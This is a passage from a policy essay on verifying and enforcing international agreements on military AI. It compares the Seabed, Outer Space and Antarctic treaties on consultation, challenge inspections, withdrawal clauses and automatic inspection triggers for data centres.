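The argument also overlooks that a ban can reduce demand. Low demand and checking can both help explain restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a deal holds without any monitoring if a state would lose more by cheating than it expects to gain. The larger the expected gain, the more monitoring the deal needs. Most likely, demand for seabed weapons was so low that an almost untested procedure was enough, while restraint in orbit also needed some ability to see what the other side was doing.

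Demand for military AI is much stronger, because armed forces already use it in war. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Pentagon strategy documents call for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment. According to the record of the ENDC, the disarmament conference in Geneva, the American delegate said in May 1969 that the seabed could not be fully demilitarized because the sea above it had been used for military action "since almost the beginning of history". Musto gives a similar reason for doubting that the Antarctic model would suit the Arctic, where Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled for decades.

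A promise about AI therefore needs either a low temptation to cheat or strong checks. The temptation may be low for a promise to keep a human in control of nuclear launch, since few leaders want software that could start a nuclear war without them, though a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still be tempted. A promise that a person will approve every target is easy to keep in peacetime, but in a war with thousands of targets an army could gain a great deal by breaking it. That promise needs strong checks, but inspectors would have to examine the networks that armies are least willing to open.

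### Responses to a suspected breach

Consultation is a good first step for AI because many warning signs will have innocent explanations. A missing approval record, for example, may turn up on another server. The seabed treaty sets no deadline for consultation, which would be a serious fault when a system can be converted to weapons use in a week. An AI agreement could require an answer within days and specify the evidence it must contain.

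Referring suspected breaches to the UN Security Council is poorly suited to an AI agreement, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto action. Russia did so in 2024, when it blocked a resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Council might still act against a smaller country that none of the three wished to protect.

Challenge inspections avoid the veto, but one state must accuse another, and states may hold back even when the suspect has no powerful protector. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed its parties to request such inspections since 1997, and none did in the first 25 years. The accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand access to the accuser's sites in return. For AI, inspectors would also have to arrive before the operator could change the software.

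A government can publish evidence of a breach without anyone's permission, but doing so can reveal how it obtained the evidence. A satellite photograph of a missile base reveals relatively little. Proof that an army had removed the approval step from its drones would probably come from an informant or a hacked computer, and the government could lose that source by publishing it. The accused army could also call the files forgeries. A government could more easily publicise a strike for which the army has no time-stamped approval, because it would need to disclose only the strike's time and place.

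Publicity also works only on governments that care about it. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention against cluster munitions, which 111 states signed, has made using these weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. They acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have used them openly anyway.

A government that suspects a breach may prefer not to say so. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The lenient judgement on the Soviet orbital tests could be an example, although the legal reasoning was respectable. The United States did publicly accuse Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

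Withdrawal is the last resort, and the three treaties set very different terms for it.

| Treaty | When a party may withdraw | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, Article XII | Only if an amendment approved at a review conference has not taken effect within two years | Two years |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XVI | At any time, without giving a reason | One year |
| Seabed Treaty, Article VIII | If "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, which it must explain to the other parties and the Security Council | Three months |

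The Antarctic Treaty has no clause letting a party withdraw because of a breach. General treaty law may allow the other parties to suspend a treaty after a serious violation, but they would first have to show that one had occurred. In 1969 the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff saw withdrawal from a seabed treaty as a way to respond to a Soviet violation without revealing how the United States had detected it. The final seabed treaty makes that harder because a withdrawing party must state the events that led it to leave.

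Even a three-month notice period is long for AI. A state that gives notice could convert its civilian models in the first week and have the system ready well before the period ended. A longer period would not help unless inspections continued during it, and it would hold the victim of a breach to its own promise while the violator went ahead. Partial responses suit AI better. Daley suggests stricter inspections and the suspension of market access, and governments could reverse either if the suspicion proved wrong.

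Under the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, no government would have to accuse another, and governments would agree to inspections before anyone knew whose site would be affected. But they would argue over the alarm settings, much as they argued in 1963 over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A rival might also set off an alarm deliberately to get inspectors into a sensitive building.

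Suppose 1,000 data centres are monitored, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. Together they would produce about 120 false alarms a year. Suppose also that two real breaches set off alarms and that inspectors are allowed only ten visits. If they chose at random from the 122 sites, they would have a 16% chance of reaching at least one of the two offenders. A second test that removed 95% of the false alarms and kept both real ones would leave eight sites, and inspectors could visit them all.

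Automatic triggers are therefore worth trying for large, undeclared training runs, which produce unusual data and last long enough for inspectors to arrive. An alarm should first lead to a request for records, and to a visit only if the records do not explain it. These triggers would not detect military use of an existing model, because an officer who asks it for a list of targets uses no more computing than one who asks for a translation.
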